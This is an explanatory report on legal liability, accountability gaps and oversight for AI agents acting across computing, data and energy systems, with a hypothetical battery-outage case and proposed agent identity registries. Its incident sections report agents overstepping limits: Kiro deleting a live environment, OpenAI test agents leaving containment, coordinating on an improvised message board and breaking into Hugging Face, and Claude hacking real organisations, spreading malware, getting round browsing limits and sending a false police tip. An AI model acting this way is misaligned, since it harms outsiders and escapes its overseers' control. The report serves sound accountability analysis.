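# Legal accountability and democratic oversight of AI systems that act across large computing infrastructure

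## What does it mean for an AI system to act at the scale of infrastructure?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, taking actions such as running code or changing records without a person approving each one. A system that reads a company's inbox, cancels orders and pays out refunds is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that drafts an email on request is not. Companies, public bodies and individuals run agents on rented computers and connect them to databases, payment systems and, less often, equipment that uses or stores electricity. Nobody can sue an agent that causes harm, because it is not a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company that can hold rights and duties. Legal accountability for AI agents is therefore largely about who must answer for the harm and whether the people affected can hold them responsible. Democratic oversight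 raises the earlier question of who decided that the agent could take these actions at all.

Researchers mostly treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four scales: autonomy, the power to affect their surroundings, the complexity of their goals, and the range of tasks they can handle. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including planning, learning and acting without outside control, and count a robot vacuum cleaner as a modest agent. They also observe that people still set most of the goals, while the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. A driverless taxi, for example, would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. This division causes much of the legal difficulty, because the person who set the goal may know very little about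 how the system pursues it.

"Infrastructure scale" describes an agent, or a group of agents, whose actions reach across computing, data or energy systems that many people depend on and several organisations own. The term is not a legal category, and no duty follows from it. It refers to the system's reach rather than its capability, so a simple agent with the right permissions can qualify, while a very capable one that only edits a single firm's spreadsheets does not.

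At this scale, the difference is mostly that several companies own the systems involved. A manager can order staff to open the logs and switch the system off inside one company, but the same steps across several companies need a contract, a favour or a court order. The people at risk change too, because many of them never agreed to deal with any of the companies. Agents already work in live systems, and Medsker and Virmani point out in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that they have deleted databases there and that nobody can simply undo the error.

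### The chain of parties

In a hypothetical case, a property company owns 300 office buildings, each with a large battery in the basement. To lower its electricity bills, it hires an energy-services firm, which sets up an AI agent with that goal and lets it charge and discharge the batteries. The agent runs on a cloud company's machines, sends requests to a model that an AI developer trained, and reads electricity prices from a data supplier. One night the data supplier publishes a price that is far too low, the agent sets every battery in one district to charge at the same minute, and a transformer trips. A clinic next door loses power, and a refrigerator full of vaccines spoils. The clinic has dealings with its electricity supplier but with none of the other companies involved.

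| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which processors it sells, and to whom | Orders, but not what the chips later run |
| Power company | Supply to the data centre and the buildings | Load on its lines, but not the reason for it |
| Data supplier | The price feed | Who subscribes, but not what they do with the prices |
| Host (the cloud company) | The machines and the customer's account | Usage and traffic, but usually not the agent's purpose |
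| Developer | The model, its updates and access to it | Requests to the model and the accounts that sent them |
| Deployer (the energy-services firm) | The agent's goal, instructions, tools and permissions | The agent's own logs, but not how the developer trained the model |
| User (the property company) | What it asks for and pays for | Bills and reports |
| Injured outsider (the clinic) | Nothing | The harm |

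One organisation can fill several of these rows. A developer that owns data centres is also a host, and a company that sets up its own agent is both deployer and user. The property company is also the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The first two rows are there because every agent needs compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres) and the electricity to run it.

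In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues named a problem they called the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains it as the limited view that companies have of the chain beyond their own contract partners. For example, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how a model's supplier can see requests and accounts but nothing the agent does in the outside world, while an investigator starts from the outside world and cannot see the requests. Attribution requires combining what each can see to link an action to the agent that took it and to the person who must answer for it.

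*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk often fails to reach the company that deploys the system: suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only once the system is running. The battery case is an example of the third. The harm came when dozens of batteries on one transformer responded to the wrong price by charging together, though the price and the charging of a single battery were each harmless alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that developers cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone combines their model with particular tools in a particular setting. It adds that some safeguards, such as blocking prohibited content, still work best inside the model. Developers are therefore sometimes best placed to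 prevent a harm that others can better foresee.

### Responsible, liable, accountable, overseen

Discussions of AI harm tend to run four different things together, and the clinic's loss pulls them apart.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Thompson (2017) sets out the standard view in *Designing Responsibility*. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence or deliberate blindness. An engineer at the energy-services firm who noticed that all the batteries could charge at once and did nothing about it is responsible in this sense, whether or not the case reaches court.

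Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to compensate or to bear a penalty. It often follows blame, but under strict liability a company must pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) favours strict liability for harms with many contributors, because the victim would otherwise bear the cost.

Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a regulator, a court, a parliamentary committee or a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to the forum and answer its questions, and it may face sanctions. Compensation alone does not meet this definition, because an insurer could pay the clinic without anyone explaining what happened.

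Democratic oversight is the ability of voters and their representatives to find out what AI agents may do and to change it. Even if the clinic got both its money and its explanation, no elected body might ever have considered whether one firm's software should hold a district's batteries. Burke (2026), a UK government policy official, writes in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* that democracies assume someone can trace consequential decisions back to a responsible person, and that AI agents stretch the chain from decision to person without removing it.

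An accountability gap exists when harm is done or power is used and nobody can be made to explain, repair or stop it. The ability to stop it, called override power, depends on practical control of the running system and may belong to someone who bears no blame.

### Why nobody answers

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn while they work may leave nobody responsible for what they do. He held that people are responsible only for what they control. An operating manual passes control from maker to operator, because the operator learns from it what the machine will do and so accepts the consequences of switching it on. If the machine departs from the manual, the maker is responsible instead. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses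 a meeting, which proves costly. The operator did not command the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Matthias called such cases, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions", the responsibility gap. He thought software agents widen it because they act out of their creator's sight and the creator may learn of a fault only much later.

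The argument needs some adjusting to fit today's agents. The lift went wrong because it kept learning while in use, whereas Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, noted that the models of their day could not learn continually. The battery agent is unpredictable because a finished model meets prices, tools and permissions that its developer never tested together, but the loss of control is much the same. A more serious weakness is that Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as one, although strict liability shows that the law can hold people responsible for what they did not control. He also concedes, in a footnote, that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. This is a large concession, because people had control over the decision to install an unpredictable lift, as they did over the decision to let one agent charge every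 battery in a district. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, finds that some philosophers accept the gap, some accept it but think it can be closed, and some deny that it exists.

Matthias's concern is that no one had enough control. Control can also be spread thinly across many people, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Blaming only individuals punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats every member as equally guilty or excuses them all.

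Thompson thinks blame can still be assigned. His 2017 essay rejects the common excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears everyone else involved, leaving nobody responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused "the blackout", but possible to say who left out a limit on how many batteries could charge at once. Where blame still cannot be assigned, Thompson would have independent, well-informed overseers appointed in advance to find and correct faults in the structure, who could be blamed if they neglected that job. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends much the same for AI: a written list, settled before deployment, of who is responsible for design, approval, operation and incident response. The remedy is easiest to apply inside a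 single organisation. It is unclear who would appoint the overseer when the parties are a power company, a cloud host and a model developer, which may share only a contract or not even that.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The second is treating "bugs" as a natural hazard for which no one is at fault. The third is blaming the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licence terms to disclaim liability for harm.

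Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the list in 2022 and found that machine learning had strengthened the barriers on it. A developer whose tumour detector is 94% accurate in testing can excuse each wrong diagnosis by saying the system is performing as expected. The researchers also noticed that manufacturers now make scapegoats of users by accusing them of misusing the product. Every company in the battery case could defend itself with something on this list. But Cooper and colleagues argue that the barriers come from how firms build and sell software and are not necessarily inherent to it. They call tracing a harm "an addressable technical challenge", even when models are built out of other models.

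### Too distributed to trace, or a convenient excuse?

The economist Jason Potts is far less hopeful. *Governing Hyperobjects* (2025) takes the term "hyperobject" from the philosopher Tim Morton, who used it for things so spread out in time and space that nobody encounters more than a fragment of them. Global warming is the usual example, and Potts adds AI. Potts argues that an authority can regulate a system only if it stands outside the system and has a model of it, as a central bank does when it watches inflation and adjusts interest rates. In Potts's view, neither condition holds for AI, because people are already inside the system they want to control, they see only part of it, and its causes and effects are too entangled to attribute easily. Potts would give up on outside control and build rules into the technology itself, for instance through contracts that software enforces.

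Potts concedes, however, that any particular AI system in use is easy to locate, contain and regulate. That concession supports most of the clinic's case, because its complaint concerns one agent with one set of permissions on one night, rather than AI as a global phenomenon. The hyperobject argument would be stronger if each building had a different owner and its own agent, all the agents ran on the same model, and all of them reacted to the same wrong price. No single battery would then have tripped the transformer, and no owner would have done anything the neighbours did not do. Responsibility for the outage would start to be hard to assign to any one owner, as it is for a hot summer.

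Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, object to the word "agent". Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that a model has more or less of, and that it comes with being open to praise, blame and demands for reasons. AI research adopted the word but dropped most of this meaning. Of six definitions from the mid-1990s that they examined, five contained no element of accountability. They see an obvious advantage in this for companies that may soon want to avoid blame for what their products do, and they warn of "agency washing" if the law ever made AI agents persons. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls the same manoeuvre "responsibility laundering".

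Denying that AI systems act does not settle who is liable for the results. Calderonio, who also denies that AI systems are agents, imagines an automated car factory that starts when a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute that was in nobody's blueprint. Calderonio holds that the robots decided nothing and only ran a program that allowed for adaptation. But he admits that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole result. The factory's designer, its owner and whoever chose to let it improvise could also be responsible, and the claim that the robots decided nothing does not help to choose among them.

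Some evidence suggests that calling an AI system an "agent" does not lead ordinary people to blame the machine in place of its owners. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants preferred to blame the human even when the human and the AI had done the same thing. The AI's degree of agency did alter their judgments of cause. They also gave the developer a strong causal role, which reduced what they attributed to the user, so some blame moved from one human to another. These participants were volunteers judging a scenario, and judges or insurers may decide differently. Actual disputes would provide better evidence by showing whether companies that advertise autonomy to customers tell courts that the agent acted alone, and whether their internal papers show that they knew of the risk.

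The hyperobject argument needs a different kind of proof. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says useful records would have to show who controlled each part of the workflow, what evidence was available, and when someone could have intervened. If investigators had such records from every company in the chain and still could not connect the harm to anyone's decision, Potts would have a strong case. Missing records do not support his argument, because a company that kept no logs has only made its own part hard to trace. Investigators could also rerun the night in simulation, removing one agent or permission at a time. If a single removal keeps the transformer running, they have found an ordinary cause and its owner. If the transformer still fails until half the agents are gone, the cause of the harm is spread across all of them.

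## What have AI agents already done across computing, data and energy systems?

AI agents already administer cloud systems, fill in forms on websites and control some cooling plants and batteries. The best-documented harm to outsiders comes from tests. Several times in 2026, models acted on somebody else's computers while AI developers and one government body were testing the models' capabilities.

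### Cloud administration

Kiro is an Amazon coding tool that can change software and cloud systems by itself. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system then went down for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and mentioned an internal post-mortem on the loss of the tools that customers use to manage their cloud spending.

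Amazon disputes this. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, the company blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and describes a brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the interruption and that it now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems. Several employees also told the Financial Times of a second incident involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon calls that report "entirely false".

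Both accounts of the December event could be true. Kiro may have deleted the environment, and it may have been able to do so only because someone had given it too much access. "User error" attributes the event to a person, unlike some of the excuses on Nissenbaum's list, but doesn't identify which person. An engineer set the access controls, but Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week. Someone had also allowed changes to live systems without a second person's review. The new review rule suggests that Amazon saw a fault in the procedure as well as in one person's settings.

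Amazon could probably trace the action easily, because it had built and deployed the tool and owned the machines. Customers could see that Cost Explorer was down, but they had no way of knowing that an agent was involved until employees talked to a newspaper.

The damage was also small compared with failures of ordinary software. Engadget reported that a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, which is fair evidence for the view that agents pose no new problem. Amazon made a similar argument about its shopping site after press reports that AI-written code had caused several outages there. It replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case its systems had let a human error spread further than it should have.

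### Agents on the web

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, so it can count who visits them. Its *Content IndependenceDay, one year on* reports that non-human traffic has exceeded 50% of internet traffic for the first time, and labels this "agent traffic". SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) gives the split in June 2026 as 57.4% bots and 42.6% humans.

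VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains that these numbers cover requests for web pages and count bots of every kind, so they do not show that agents make up most of the traffic. Many of the bots only copy what they find. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for collecting AI training data, up from 22% in spring 2025. Another 36% or more came from crawlers that mix search, training and work for agents, so even Cloudflare cannot cleanly separate out the work for agents.

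Older figures give a better idea of the scale. Search Engine Journal, citing Cloudflare's review of 2025, reports that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made an average of 4.2% of web page requests that year, ranging from 2.4% in April to 6.4% in June. Agents would account for only part of that share. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a study by the security firm Human Security of more than a quadrillion online interactions from the same year. The study found that traffic from AI systems nearly tripled, and that traffic from agents and AI-driven browsers grew much faster but remained "a tiny percentage of the total". More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to shopping, media and travel sites.

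The agents' share has probably risen since, but none of these sources gives a separate figure for 2026. The number of requests is also a poor guide to how much an agent can do, because an agent can cancel an order or file a police report with a single request, while a crawler may request a million pages without changing anything.

### Cooling plants, batteries and the grid

In energy, the main distinction is between software that advises an operator and software that operates the equipment. Google's data centres have used both. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. That system made recommendations, and staff decided whether to follow them. By 2018 a newer version directly controlled cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would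 affect energy use, and sent instructions to the local control system, which checked them against safety limits before carrying them out. Operators could take back control at any time. Since Google owned the software, the equipment and the buildings, Google itself would have borne the losses from most failures.

Software that controls batteries is closer to the example of the clinic and its spoiled vaccines. Tesla's Autobidder offers a battery's power for sale on electricity markets, then charges and discharges the battery to match, within limits the owner sets. Nobody approves each trade, so Autobidder counts as an agent in the broad sense, although it is a specialised trading program, unlike a language model that can attempt almost any task.

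Using AI agents to run a whole transmission grid is still largely a research project. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has held competitions in which AI agents try to keep a simulated network running by rerouting power and adjusting generators.

So far, AI has affected power systems mainly through the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Those totals cover all data centre activity, much of which is unrelated to AI.

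### The Hugging Face intrusion

Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The models left their test environment and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

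The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and other credentials, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

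Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and reports that the company had informed law enforcement. Staff could tell from the log that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model it used or who was running it. When they gave the log to commercial AI models for analysis, the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the company's own machines.

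OpenAI did not yet know it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later an alarm went off about strange activity inside OpenAI's network, but at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

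This incident is an example of the split view that *Who Owns This Agent?* describes. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what happened but did not know who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know they were connected to an intrusion. Conditions for attribution were unusually good, because OpenAI had trained the models, set the task and run the test, so no contract separated the agents from the people in charge of them, and Hugging Face had kept good logs. Even so, a week passed after the intrusion ended before OpenAI understood that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is accurate for the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face's disclosure was already three days old by then.

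OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to respond. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call concluded that the test could continue. An outage on July 4 led to a security investigation, but OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders handling that investigation did not know the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

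Those missed chances are a reason not to treat the intrusion as one of Matthias's responsibility gaps. People at OpenAI knew that agents were getting round their restrictions, and the company could have stopped the tests, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Thompson's problem of many hands fits better, since the knowledge and the authority to act on it were in different parts of the company.

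Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. The report appeared on August 26, together with an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the review's count of about 700 attacking agents with the earlier impression that there had been one or two. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents using the message board at about 1,200.

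The review's main limit was that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13 (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June, the alarm of July 19 and the decisions that followed. Three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove material from their account, but according to the statement reproduced in Pacifici (2026), it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases the reviewers point out. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' behavior but depends largely on OpenAI to learn how its managers acted.

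Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. Modal confirmed that they had not compromised the platform itself. The agents also used accounts on four other services, one of them to store stolen material. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services but did not name them all. The agents broke into OpenAI's systems as well, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

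Hugging Face handled the immediate cleanup, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials and bringing in forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and to release the full details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In its announcement, OpenAI offered help with the investigation and access to its restricted programme for security professionals. In late August, Axios reported, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

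### Claude on other people's systems

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to the headline on Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that in one case Claude uploaded malware, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

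Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case. The company found the transcripts in August while assembling files for METR. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside system in January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as serious as the four and says the company has notified everyone affected.

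A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then, and the model ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on August 4 and has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. Because the deployer was part of the state, ministers and Parliament have a more direct claim to an explanation than they would from a private company.

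Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less dramatic behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

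The best-known example began on July 18. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to remember someone in the area who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

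The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Police first learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was more than two months after the event and two days before Anthropic published its findings. Police officials later met company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and told them to stop their systems from sending false information to the police.

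The harm was slight, and Anthropic is probably right to rank it well below the break-ins, but the case is more troubling for accountability than the harm suggests. The police had the false tip in their files the whole time and had no reason to connect an anonymous message with an AI company. A detective who followed it up could not have identified the sender without Anthropic's records, and for more than two months Anthropic either had not found the relevant record or had not told the police.

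Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the October cases as "minimal". Outsiders can hardly check this, because the company did not name the organisations involved. Some had asked for anonymity, and naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified each government agency and briefed the White House. Prokerala reports that the episodes prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, and that Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

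### How the cases came to light

| Case | Who could identify the agent | Who told the people affected | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon | Customers saw the outage; employees told the press about Kiro | AWS and users of Cost Explorer |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Hugging Face found out itself; OpenAI identified the source | Hugging Face, for its repairs and investigation; OpenAI, for its own |
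| Claude's four break-ins, disclosed July and September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | The organisations entered and the owners of 15 systems that ran malware |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Philadelphia police, in staff time |

In every row, identifying the agent depended on records that the developer held. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but it is a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring. A small business or a town council would be much less likely to detect one.

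The public record therefore depends on which companies search their records and publish what they find. Anthropic appears often in this history partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that never searched would have nothing to disclose and would look safer. Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems in testing, Axios reports, and OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Nobody can use these disclosures to rank the companies, because each decided for itself what to look for and what was serious enough to mention.

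The record is also a poor guide to how often agents go wrong. Nine runs out of 43 is a high proportion, but those runs combined a hacking task, an open internet connection and missing safeguards. Most of the 481 million transcripts that yielded four cases showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to harm anyone outside. OpenAI offers some evidence that ordinary products are safer. When it repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. However, OpenAI designed that test after the incident, and the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

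Commercial deployments are harder to examine than tests. A developer that runs a test keeps the transcripts and can search them again months later, as Anthropic did. When a customer runs an agent, the customer holds many of the logs and may not want to publish embarrassing ones. The Kiro incident is the only one here from everyday commercial work, and the public learned of it through employees who spoke to a reporter. Without a legal duty to report, similar incidents at other companies could easily have passed as routine outages.

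## How can an agent's action be traced to a responsible person?

Philadelphia police learned who had sent the false tip they had received because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. Anyone harmed by an agent needs a way to trace its action to a responsible person, even when nobody comes forward. Lawyers, AI researchers and companies that sell internet addresses have proposed ways to do this, mostly by giving agents identifiers a little like number plates. Most of the technology exists, but nobody yet runs a registry that agents and the businesses they deal with generally use.

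### A break-in that nobody claims

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined householder in 2030 whose phone offers to speed up the home internet connection. When the householder taps "Yes", the agent, a future version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on an OpenAI model, and sends a group of small open-source Qwen models to probe nearby routers. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection could be 60% better. Three months later, two FBI officers come to the door. The home network has been using other people's routers, including a defence contractor's, which one of the agents entered with default credentials.

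The householder asks Claude to investigate. MeshBoost, a network-mapping service that the Qwen models had consulted, replies that its AI systems only pass on data from users. The Qwen models stopped running months ago. A log shows that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody claims it.

Tracing an action is difficult partly because the seventeen copies began as identical, so the model's name in a log does not show which copy acted or who instructed it. The work also passed through several companies' systems, and each company holds only its own part of the record. The Qwen models existed just long enough to do their job. The name in the log might even be false. The householder's log might look the same in another version of the story, in which one user tricks an OpenAI model into ignoring its safeguards and has it build a network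 of hijacked machines through home-optimisation services, and its Qwen helpers lead an innocent Claude into a trap.

Anyone who builds or uses agents risks liability for them, so Arbel and colleagues expect that even well-meaning people will prefer, other things being equal, that their agents be hard to trace.

Ordinary companies already have a milder form of this problem. Agents often access other systems with an API key, a secret string that a program sends to show that it may use a service. The key identifies an account, so if ten agents share the account, it does not show which of them acted. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that API keys and other machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Agents also pass instructions and credentials to one another, and companies rarely verify those links cryptographically or decide who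 is responsible for them.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity ties an AI system's act to a human principal, much as banks' customer identity checks let investigators connect a suspicious payment with a person. Thick identity tells agents apart by sorting models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with coherent goals.

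They want thick identity because they think owners will often be unable to predict or supervise what their agents do, and that the law will then need to put pressure on the agents themselves. They compare agents to employees, saying that if a Wal-Mart worker went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse to punish only Wal-Mart.

Pressure on AI agents works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything, so the law has to treat the pair as one. The correct number of agents therefore depends on their goals, which researchers cannot reliably read from a model's internal workings. Behaviour is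 a poor guide too, since two copies can act alike while pursuing different goals. An agent may also change its model, instructions and memory piece by piece during one long project, and there is no agreed rule for when it becomes a different agent. Arbel and colleagues would avoid the counting problem with an algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI agents run.

The clinic that lost its vaccines does not need thick identity. It needs a person or company to hold to account, because the battery agent has no money to pay compensation. Thin identity still requires investigators to tell running copies of a model apart, because two customers may run agents on the same model and the wrong customer could be blamed. A label on each copy is enough for this, whatever the copy's goals.

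### The workshop scheme, step by step

In August 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the identification scheme that came out of the meeting. The battery agent shows how it would work.

The energy-services firm first registers the agent with a third-party registry and links it to a legal person as its principal. The agent then receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Hadfield and her co-authors liken this to a licence plate, because it means little on its own but lets the registry find the person behind it. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each business sees a different identifier for the same user, so businesses cannot pool their records. If it means that here,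 the comparison is slightly off, because two buildings might hold records of the same agent under different identifiers that only the registry could match.

The firm also files an agent profile, which would include an "agent bill of materials" listing the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone and the agent's provider. It also names the principal, sets out what the agent may do and who approved it, and can include other details, such as the agent's purpose.

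When the agent tries to do business, the other party decides how closely to check its identity. An electricity exchange could skip the check, confirm only that the identifier exists, or query parts of the profile, for example to see whether the agent has authority to trade large sums. A neutral third party can hold sensitive details in what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow, and would release them only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm. English courts have made comparable orders since the 1970s, when the House of Lords ordered the customs service to name the importers of a chemical that infringed a patent.

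The name the scheme produces may be less useful than it seems. The scheme identifies the legal person on whose behalf the agent ultimately acts. In the battery case that is the property company, which has seen only bills and reports, while a different firm set the agent's goal and permissions. The clinic would therefore need the court's order to cover the provider and the record of who authorised the agent, as well as the principal.

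### Identifying the copy, or checking its authority

In an earlier paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed attaching an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session with a model. They compare this to aircraft, where an ID picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. Someone about to deal with an AI system could look up its safety certifications, an investigator could find out whom to investigate, and a person facing a malfunction could find out whom to ask to shut it down. When many copies of a system have different tasks, an ID for each instance works better than one shared identifier. The workshop scheme addresses more fully who may see the principal's name, and when.

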